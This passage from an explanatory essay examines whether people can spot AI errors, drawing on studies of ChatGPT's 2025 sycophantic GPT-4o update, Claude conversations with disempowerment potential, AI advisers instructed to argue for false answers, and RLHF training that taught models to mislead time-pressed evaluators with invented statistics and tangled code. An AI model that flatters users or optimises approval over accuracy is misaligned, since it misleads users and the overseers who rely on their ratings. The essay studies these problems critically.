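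A retest would also need to cover other languages. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English. Someone who writes hesitant English may write excellent Portuguese, and the audit's result for hesitant English does not establish how well an assistant serves that person in Portuguese.

### Are people happiest where they can't see the errors?

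To measure satisfaction, Chatterji and colleagues had a classifier look at what each user wrote next in the conversation and label the exchange good, bad or unknown. In late 2024, good exchanges were about three times as common as bad ones. By July 2025 they were more than four times as common. Solveo gives the paper's figures for three topics:

| Topic | Good exchanges for each bad one |
|---|---|
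| Self-expression | more than 7 |
| Technical help | 2.7 |
| Multimedia | 1.7 |

At first sight, people seem happiest where mistakes are hardest to see. Users can easily tell that something is wrong when a program crashes or a person is missing from a picture. They can't spot a bad answer about a drug interaction as easily, at least while they are still in the conversation. A patient who is wrongly told that there are "no reported interactions" would probably type "thanks", and the classifier would label the exchange good.

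But ChatGPT may just have been worse at code and pictures. Writing a program that runs is harder than explaining a well-known fact, and image generation was a newer skill. Self-expression is also a bad example of a topic with hidden errors. People who chat for fun are the best judges of whether they had fun, so their high ratings can be trusted.

We can't tell from the ratings which of these explanations is right, because approval depends both on how many answers are wrong and on how many of the wrong ones users accept. If we ignore the unknowns, a ratio of 2.7 means that 73% of technical exchanges were good. Suppose users on any topic approve nine in ten right answers. The technical figure would then fit about 21% of answers being wrong and users accepting one in ten of those. If 86% of exchanges on another topic were good, it could be because only 5% of the answers were wrong and users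 again accepted one in ten of those. It could also be that 21% were wrong, as on technical topics, but users accepted seven in ten of them.

Chatterji and colleagues also found that asking messages scored higher than the other two kinds. Search Engine Journal notes that this held both for the automated classifier and for users' own feedback. This agreement suggests that the classifier classifies users' reactions correctly, but it is weaker evidence that the answers were correct. Both measures depend on the same person noticing a mistake, so an error that the user missed would raise both.

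The improvement over time is easier to interpret. The most likely explanation is that the answers got better, since users probably didn't become much worse at spotting errors in less than a year. People may also have asked about different things, or ChatGPT may have become more pleasing without becoming more accurate. Pleasing but inaccurate answers became a serious problem for OpenAI in April 2025.

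### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and found within days that it was far too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to favour agreement or flattery over accuracy "sycophancy".

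OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, some reflecting whether answers are correct or safe and others whether users like them. For this update, the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so there was good reason to expect the signal to help, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

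The update generally did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users', and those who received it seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who try out each model before release thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They worried more about its tone and style than about sycophancy. An evaluation for sycophancy might have settled the question, but OpenAI had none in its release process. The company followed the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later described as wrong.

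The A/B tests were unlikely to catch the problem because they measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between pairs of answers, and how people used the product. Training on thumbs-up ratings should raise those ratings whether the answers become more useful or only more flattering, so a test that counts the same ratings will look like a success in either case. The expert testers were valuable because they judged the model by a different standard.

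By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. User feedback was among the signals it had been watching, so users helped to expose a fault they had also helped to cause. People can tell that an assistant is gushing without any domain knowledge, but they would have noticed much less to complain about if the update had instead made ChatGPT slightly worse at pharmacology.

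OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It did not say it would stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward. OpenAI had counted usage patterns in its tests, but in a later statement about ChatGPT's purpose it wrote that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked.

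In the GPT-4o case, ratings favoured agreement. This problem is related to a lack of domain knowledge but distinct from it, since even an experienced investor may enjoy hearing that a reckless plan is brilliant, and may give the answer a thumbs-up while partly aware that the plan is bad. Both problems occur together when the user is mistaken about the facts. Someone who knows little about a subject has more false beliefs for an assistant to agree with, and less knowledge to help them question that agreement.

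OpenAI's account can't show how much of the damage came from ratings by users who were fooled rather than flattered. It also can't isolate the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the same update changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past chats and added fresher data. The company offered its explanation as an early assessment, a week after the release. Measuring the effect of user ratings requires training experiments that change only the feedback.

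### Approval for advice that takes over

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has looked for a similar pattern in its own records. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations for signs that Claude might weaken people's judgment. They used Clio, a tool that uses language models to classify and summarise conversations while protecting users' privacy.

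The classifiers checked whether a conversation might give the user a distorted picture of reality, lead them to adopt a moral judgment that isn't really theirs, or lead them to act against their own values. Sharma and colleagues illustrate these dangers with the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into ranking the economy above nature, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

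A transcript rarely shows what somebody went on to believe or do, so the paper measures what it calls "disempowerment potential", the chance that a conversation could have these effects, and treats evidence of actual effects separately. Some conversations do contain such evidence. Some users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed and acted on them. Others sent messages that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

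Severe cases were rare. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. In one group of conversations, which ran to 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude wrote users' romantic messages for them, including emojis, and told them how many hours to wait before replying. In others, it called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account.

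To study ratings, Sharma and colleagues used conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 on which users had given feedback. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers received a thumbs-up at a higher rate than the baseline, so the people whose judgment was most at risk were, on average, more pleased than other users.

Part of this difference may come from the subject matter. The risky conversations are concentrated in personal topics, and ChatGPT's users were happiest with self-expression and much less happy with technical help. A relationship chat might be rated higher than a debugging session even if neither was harmful. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them.

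Another of the paper's experiments is less open to this objection. The researchers wrote artificial prompts and had a preference model (also called a reward model) choose between responses. The model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes preferred the response with more potential to disempower the user. A difference in topic can't explain this, because the model was comparing answers to the same prompt. But the result reflects a model's predictions of what people should prefer, and the prompts did not come from real users.

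Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term approval may be a poor guide to people's long-term interests. Alternatively, they suggest, people may have a robust desire to defer. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say or wrote "you know better than me". If they wanted someone else to decide for them, a thumbs-up accurately records that they got what they wanted. The paper does not treat deference as harmful in itself, since people sometimes have good reasons to let others decide.

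A rating given at the end of a chat comes too early to distinguish users who wanted to defer from users who failed to see a problem. Asking the same users again a few weeks later would help. Those who wanted to defer should still be content, while those who missed a problem might have changed their minds, like the users who regretted sending Claude's messages.

Only the first of the three dangers closely fits the argument about domain knowledge. A user who can't tell whether Claude's account of the world is accurate is much like the patient with the Paxlovid prescription. But the user is the expert on what they value. The relationship cases fall in between, because the user knows far more about their partner than Claude does, but may not know what psychologists mean by "narcissistic" or how little anyone can conclude from one side of a quarrel.

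Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data during the year, especially after May 2025. The rise coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but Sharma and colleagues are unsure of the cause. Different people may have started to leave feedback, or users may have come to trust AI more.

### What users write when they notice a mistake

Thumbs-up ratings are crude feedback. Users also tell assistants in words what went wrong, or repeat a question until they get a proper answer. Earlier researchers concluded that these remarks are too noisy to use effectively. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the remarks are valuable and that the usual way of evaluating them hides this.

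The researchers had a language model search public collections of real conversations for places where users corrected the assistant, complained, asked for clarification or rephrased a request. A second model discarded remarks that reflected only one person's wishes. For example, if someone asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan, the first recipe was not wrong. About 48% of the remarks remained.

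Don-Yehiya and colleagues then took 1,000 of these cases and had two models rewrite each criticised answer, once with the user's remark and once without it. A stronger model judged whether each rewrite fixed the problem. The larger of the two, Gemini 3 Flash, succeeded 70% of the time without the remark and 89% with it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 26% to 53%. Users had evidently noticed problems that the models often missed, even when asked to improve the answer.

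The researchers also made 2,000 artificial cases by having a model plant errors in good answers to difficult questions. In one case, the model removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Feedback helped here too. The same model also wrote the feedback, so these cases show what accurate feedback can do, but not whether a real user would have spotted the missing condition.

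In some cases, only the rewrite made with feedback fixed the problem. The stronger model then compared the two rewrites without seeing the feedback, and should have preferred the fixed one every time.

| Cases and rewriting model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer when only one was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% | 34% |
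| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% | 54% |
| Planted errors, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors, small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |

The judge could also declare a tie, so the remaining cases were not all wins for the unfixed answer. Even so, 34% is a very poor result, and a developer who relied on this judge could easily conclude that user feedback made answers worse.

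Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that a model has trouble recognising a correction it could not have made itself. They tested this with planted errors, having the large model judge pairs of rewrites by the small one. The large model chose correctly 87.7% of the time on questions where it had been able to fix the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback. AI judges, like patients, can therefore have trouble checking answers they could not have produced themselves, and a company that replaced its users' corrections with a model's verdicts might lose the information the model lacked.

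This is the best evidence from live assistants that users' feedback is worth more than the pessimistic argument implies. But the figures for real conversations are unreliable because there was no ground truth, so "fixed" means only that the rewrite had addressed the user's remark. If a user said a correct answer was mistaken, a rewrite that adopted the user's error could count as a success.

When people checked a sample of the verdicts on real conversations, agreement was only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. The 34% and 54% in the table depend on the weak verdicts on real conversations. In some of the judge's apparent mistakes, the supposedly fixed answer may really have been worse.

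The conversations also come from people who had noticed something to complain about. A patient who believes that Paxlovid and verapamil are safe together has no correction to write, so the case never enters the data. Written corrections can make good use of what users know, but they don't reveal the errors users miss. The study's annotators had the same difficulty when they checked the planted errors, and had to set aside 16 of 110 samples because they didn't know the subject well enough to judge.

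## Experiments with people who ask about things they do not know

To count the errors that users miss, researchers have to know which answers are wrong, so several teams have planted the errors themselves. They give people an AI adviser, control its answers, and record how often people follow its advice.

### Advisers with a record of being wrong

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments of this kind. Participants first answered 30 questions, each with two possible answers. Half were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day was half as big as on day ten. The answer is day nine, but day five is tempting. Another was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. The researchers wanted questions that people get wrong, and in a trial run the average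 score was 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. It was told to argue for an assigned answer as effectively as it could, and was allowed to say false things. On the first four questions it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer. Only some participants saw the right answer after each conversation.

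The table shows how many participants gave up their own answer to the fifth question.

| Participant's own answer | Feedback | Adviser right four times | Adviser right twice | Adviser never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

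The lower two rows come from the third experiment, which had 420 students. Its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser always defended a wrong answer. The 67% therefore dropped a correct answer they had been almost certain of, because an adviser that had been right four times argued against it.

Feedback protected people from the bad adviser, but it also seems to have made the good adviser's one error more persuasive, since only 38% of those without feedback fell for it. People learned from feedback how often the adviser was right, but not which answer would be wrong. Commercial assistants are right far more often than not, so a regular user who does find out whether their answers were right may come to trust them in much the same way.

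Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

People who were unsure of their own answer kept following the bad adviser even when they knew its record of errors. After four errors in a row, 61% still switched to its answer, although that group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. The conversations also made people more certain without making them more accurate. In the first experiment, average confidence on the fifth question rose from 21% to 76%, while the share of right answers went from 51% to 47%.

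Much of the effect came from the arguing. In the third experiment, 42% of participants who had a conversation switched, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message naming an answer.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and gave every participant feedback. Across all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with a human 65% of the time. A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

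These humans, though, were other participants rather than experts, and they had to defend an assigned answer to a question they might have got wrong themselves. Even when the assigned answer was right, they said something false in 35% of conversations (one claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall), compared with about 5% for GPT-5. The experiment shows that GPT-5 argues better than a stranger with no special knowledge, but it did not test whether people would believe GPT-5 over an expert such as their pharmacist.

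The other results also need caution. Participants earned nothing for a right answer and were not allowed to look things up. An assistant that is wrong by accident may be easier to catch than one told to win the argument, or it may be harder to catch if it shows fewer signs of difficulty defending its answer. GPT-4.5 sometimes conceded, and almost all of its concessions came when it was defending a falsehood. It conceded more than half the time when it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough.

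### How much knowledge helps

If people can tell good arguments from bad ones, an adviser should persuade them more often when it is right. Jones and colleagues call this a truth advantage. To look for it, they pooled the questions on which the adviser's record could not explain the result. The AI advisers persuaded 81% of the people who disagreed with them when defending a right answer and 71% when defending a wrong one.

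Almost all of that advantage came from participants who were already confident. The fitted advantage was about one percentage point for someone 50% confident in their own answer and about 17 points for someone 90% confident. Over that range, the estimated share of people with right answers who were misled into switching fell from 82% to 60%. Encouragingly, people with wrong answers stayed fairly easy to correct even when they were confident, and the estimated share who switched fell only from 83% to 77%.

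The result is less encouraging for people who ask because they don't know. They are mostly unsure, and with unsure participants the adviser did about as well with a falsehood as with the truth. Feeling sure is also a poor guide to being right, at least on trick questions like these. Of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right at the start, but they were no better at resisting wrong advice. Those who resisted it better tended to score higher on "need for cognition", psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys hard thinking. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiment had very few real experts to compare with the novices. An introductory physics course may also do little to help a student resist an adviser that can produce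 equations faster than the student can check them.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, found that participants who called a topic familiar were more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong. The 199 participants answered six obscure factual questions, such as which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. Beside each question they saw a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time. But they rated their familiarity after reading the chatbot's answer, so its fluent text may have made the topic feel familiar.

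A proper comparison of novices and experts would first test people's knowledge of a subject, then show everyone the same answers with planted errors and count how many errors each group caught. None of these experiments did that. The large ones relied on self-ratings. The comparison by Krichevsky and colleagues used real differences in expertise, but had only one doctor at each level and no answer key. The best evidence that knowledge helps therefore comes from single questions, where people who already had the right answer, and knew they had it, were harder to fool. It is still unknown how many more errors an expert would catch across a whole subject.

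### Describing the problem and judging the reply

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested people on medical scenarios, which are much closer to a patient's decision about whether to call an ambulance than trick questions about sourdough are. They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema.

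Participants chose what they would do on a five-step scale, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios before, supplied the lists of relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search or their own knowledge.

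The models did very well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the full scenario. People using the same models did badly:

| How often at least one relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Anywhere in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

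The drop between the top two rows happened before anyone had an answer to judge. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant left important information out of the first message. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors interview patients partly because patients don't know which symptoms matter, so here a lack of medical knowledge made the answer worse.

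The models also made errors. Sometimes a model focused its answer on an incidental detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The drop to the bottom row bears more directly on whether people can check answers. A correct condition came up in about two-thirds of the conversations, but at most about a third of the final answers included one. Models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so picking conditions from the conversation at random would have been almost as accurate.

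This is good evidence that laypeople struggle to judge medical suggestions, but it probably overstates the problem somewhat. Participants received a flat £2.25 and were not actually ill. Some may have written down one condition and moved on without having rejected the others. A few also found ways to check the suggestions. One held back a symptom and later used it to test the model's suggestion, which takes no medical training.

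The control group had no more medical knowledge than the others, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Perhaps a web page that lists the symptoms of meningitis lets people compare the list with their own symptoms, while a chatbot's reply presents the comparison as already made. The experiment did not test that explanation. The groups did not differ detectably in choosing what to do, and about 43% of all answers to that question were right. The models alone were right 56.3% of the time on the same question, so many people would have chosen wrongly even if they had always followed the models' advice.

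The data date from August to October 2024, and the companies have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to know more medicine but are unsure whether users would benefit. A model that asked the right follow-up questions could prevent much of the loss at the top of the table. One that named fewer wrong conditions would also leave the user with less to sort out, but neither improvement would make the user better at spotting the remaining errors.

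A developer could not learn how well real patients would do by having another AI play the patient. When the researchers tried this, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also did badly on different scenarios than people did.

### Being unable to check, and not bothering to

People often don't try to judge the answer, although all of the above assumes that they do. Shaw and Nave (2026) show this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, using puzzles that almost anyone can check.

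The puzzles come from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents. One addition is enough to check this answer. The bat would cost $1.10, so the pair would cost $1.20, which is too much. The correct answer is 5 cents.

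Participants answered seven questions of this kind. Some had no help. Others could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short justification. In the first study, people without AI got 45.8% right. People with access to it got 71.0% right on the questions where it was correct and 31.5% where it was wrong. They consulted it on only about half the questions, and when they did, they usually did what it said:

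| Study and condition | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds a question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Study 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Study 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

The last column measures roughly the same thing as *a* − *b*, the gap between approval of right and wrong answers, although following an answer is not quite the same as giving it a thumbs-up. For the made-up users with little domain knowledge, the gap was 20 points. For real people doing arithmetic, it was smaller than that in four of the five conditions here.

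Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Missing domain knowledge cannot be the cause, because participants in the last row did far better with no extra knowledge of the subject. They earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and were told after every question whether they had got it right. With both the payment and the feedback, the share who rejected wrong advice rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. Because the two were introduced together, the study can't show which mattered more.

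Even so, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Effort helps most when the answer contains a sign of the error that a careful reader can find. A patient offered a large reward could reread "no reported interactions" many times without discovering the liver enzyme, though the reward might lead the patient to ring the pharmacist.

Yazan and colleagues studied whether people check a chatbot's answers. They put a web search button beside the chatbot's answer, and a browser extension recorded which pages participants visited. Most of the 199 participants were consistent, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more checked less, but the researchers measured trust after the experiment, which may have affected it. Participants also searched more when they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

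Whether the chatbot was wrong made no detectable difference. The argument about domain knowledge predicts this, since people can't check only the wrong answers if those look like right ones. Checking every answer avoids the problem, but it takes enough time to remove much of the reason for asking a chatbot.

Checking did not reliably help either. Visiting more websites was not associated with better answers. Consulting a second AI was, but the benefit was clear only when the first chatbot had been right, so the second seems to have confirmed correct answers more than it exposed wrong ones. This was a hard test, because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict and chatbots make mistakes. A leaflet that lists verapamil by name would be a much better source than the pages these participants found.

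Tone also mattered somewhat. Participants agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when it wrote in a friendly style with emojis than when it wrote neutrally, though the evidence is weaker when right and wrong answers are combined. In the conversations collected by Jones and colleagues, participants were also more likely to be persuaded when the AI adviser flattered them in its first message. But the flattery was not randomly assigned, so the adviser may have flattered people who already seemed persuadable.

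### How well people think they did

People who know they can't judge an answer may at least treat it with care. To know this, they need a fairly accurate sense of their own performance, which AI may distort.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, had 246 people use ChatGPT to help solve 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance exam. They scored about 13 on average, three points better than a comparison group from earlier research that had worked without AI, but they believed they had scored about 17. The researchers found the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, which had its own comparison group and paid participants for assessing themselves accurately.

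On tests like this, the people who do worst usually overestimate themselves most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). When participants used ChatGPT, the effect disappeared, and strong and weak performers misjudged themselves similarly. Participants who knew more about AI were more confident but less accurate in judging their own scores. These results count against the simple claim that only novices fail to notice an assistant's errors.

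But a "weak performer" here is someone who scored badly with ChatGPT's help, not necessarily someone who knows little about logic. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the research from a Helsinki computing institute, reports that participants rarely sent more than one prompt per question. Many just copied the problem in and accepted the solution. If most people hand in ChatGPT's answers, their scores mainly reflect which questions ChatGPT got wrong and depend little on any skill of their own that they could assess. The study shows that people across the range of scores overrate what they produce with AI, but it can't show whether a logician would have caught more of the mistakes.

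Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's first study, access to AI raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong. People who received more wrong answers were not noticeably less confident.

Not every experiment finds overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they guessed too low. The error was 0.93 questions for people who had no AI and 0.53 for those who had ordinary AI help, but the five groups did not differ significantly. A different kind of test may be enough to make people underestimate their scores instead of overestimating them.

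Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, reviews this research and argues that with AI, the quality of what people produce no longer shows how well they understand it. A novice's essay used to read like one, which gave the novice a clue to how little they understood. Koch also notes that the evidence is narrow and comes mostly from law school logic problems, maths tutoring and surveys of office workers. People can rely on AI too little as well as too much. In one experiment Koch describes, people who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have taken.

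### Effects on real work

Failing to catch errors matters less if the advice is good enough. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. With the tool, agents resolved about 14% more problems per hour. Novices and the least skilled agents improved by roughly a third, while the most experienced improved little. Agents with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

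Nicholas Otis and colleagues studied 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half could ask a GPT-4 business mentor for advice over WhatsApp, and the others received an ordinary business guide. On average, the mentor made no difference. But in the first version of the paper, it improved results by about 20% for owners whose businesses had been doing well and worsened them by about 10% for those who had been struggling.

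The advice was much easier to check in the support chats. An agent who sends a bad suggestion hears from the customer within minutes that the software still doesn't work, and can try something else. The company also knew which past chats had gone well, and the tool drew on what the company's best agents had written. In effect, someone who knew more had checked much of the advice before a novice saw it.

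A shopkeeper who cuts prices on the mentor's advice may wait weeks for profits to change, and then can't tell whether the price cut, a bad harvest or a new competitor caused the change. Otis and colleagues initially suggested that the struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. That would fit the worry that people ask most about subjects on which they are least able to judge the reply.

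Checkability is only one possible explanation. The two studies differ in almost everything else, including the tool, the country and what "weak" means. A new support agent lacks experience, whereas a struggling shopkeeper may have had plenty of experience but too little money to carry out any plan well. Neither study measured how often people noticed a bad suggestion.

In schools, students' work with AI does get checked, but only later, when they are tested without it. Koch describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students who practised with AI tutors over a term. Those with a plain GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better while they had it. On later tests without it, they did 17% worse than students who had never used one. A second tutor, designed to make students work through their reasoning before it revealed an answer, raised practice scores by 127% and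 prevented most of the later drop in test scores.

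## Paid raters, and experiments that train models on human approval

AI companies also pay people to judge answers. A company can choose whom it pays, so in principle it can send each answer to someone who knows the subject. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had moved in the opposite direction with its Gemini assistant.

The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) quotes their old and new instructions. The old instructions told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked the "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to rate it, while the new ones told them not to "skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge". Raters now had to judge the parts they understood and add a note about their lack of knowledge.

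Contractors who rate Gemini's answers could once skip prompts outside their expertise. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* gives the example of a doctor passing on a question about law. A new rule let raters skip a prompt only if a lot of information was missing, or if the content was harmful and required special consent forms. According to Engadget, one contractor objected that skipping had improved accuracy by passing prompts to people with more expertise. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* raises the concern that Gemini might give people more wrong information on sensitive subjects such as healthcare.

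Google's spokesperson, Shira McNamara, replied that raters also comment on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms". She said Google uses the ratings in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If so, a rater's mistake about verapamil is never used as a reward in training. But a company that measures progress this way may also use the ratings to decide which version of a model to release, and would then favour versions whose mistakes non-experts accept. OpenAI made a similar error with GPT-4o when it trusted users' reactions over its testers' doubts. Google could use the raters' notes to set aside verdicts from people who didn't know the subject, but McNamara didn't say in her statement whether it does.

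It is unclear whether the 2024 rule still applies. WIRED's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* describes thousands of contractors, at GlobalLogic and elsewhere, who evaluate, edit or rewrite Gemini's answers to make them sound more human and "intelligent". WIRED says this work teaches chatbots the right responses. That influence sounds more direct than what McNamara described, but McNamara was talking about ratings, not rewritten answers.

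### Before and after RLHF

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training a model on human approval makes people accept more of its wrong answers. They compared people's verdicts on answers the model gave before and after this training, using two tasks with known right answers.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage, usually several thousand words long, and argued for its choice. Evaluators saw the argument and the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a puzzle. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests. The correct answers to the reading questions came from several people who had read the passages without a time limit. An average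 of 34 tests per program determined whether the code was correct.

The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering who had used Python. They earned more for correct verdicts, up to $9 for a program. They lacked time more than domain knowledge, but someone who has three minutes to judge a passage too long to read in that time is in much the same position as someone who doesn't know the subject.

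People are too slow to score every answer during training, so Wen and colleagues automated the scoring. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The correlation between this crude reward and evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

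RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved their answers more often and made more mistakes:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False positives, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
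| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, the evaluators in the second row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance. The last column shows *b*, the chance that an evaluator approves a wrong answer, which rose by 18 to 24 points. To make the comparison fair, this column includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

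The evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the wrong answers had changed. Before RLHF, a wrong argument might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, wrong arguments supported one answer throughout, using invented statistics or well-chosen quotations. The programs became more tangled, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same puzzle passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

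To test whether the reward was the cause, Wen and colleagues repeated the training but rewarded the reading model only for right answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Both models became more accurate. When people evaluated answers to 160 of the original 250 questions, false positives rose much less than before. The reading model's explanations were often unconvincing, because the training hadn't rewarded good explanations, and many evaluators said they were unsure.

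Approval of these more accurate models rose only slightly or fell. A company that relied on these evaluators to choose between the two kinds of training would probably have kept the worse model.

### Problems with the reading task

The reading results are weaker than they look. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, an ICLR Blogposts article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the training code cut each story to about a tenth of the average length and gave the reward model no story at all. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

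A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by arguing better. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, the trained model picked the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason step by step. With these changes, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed near 50%.

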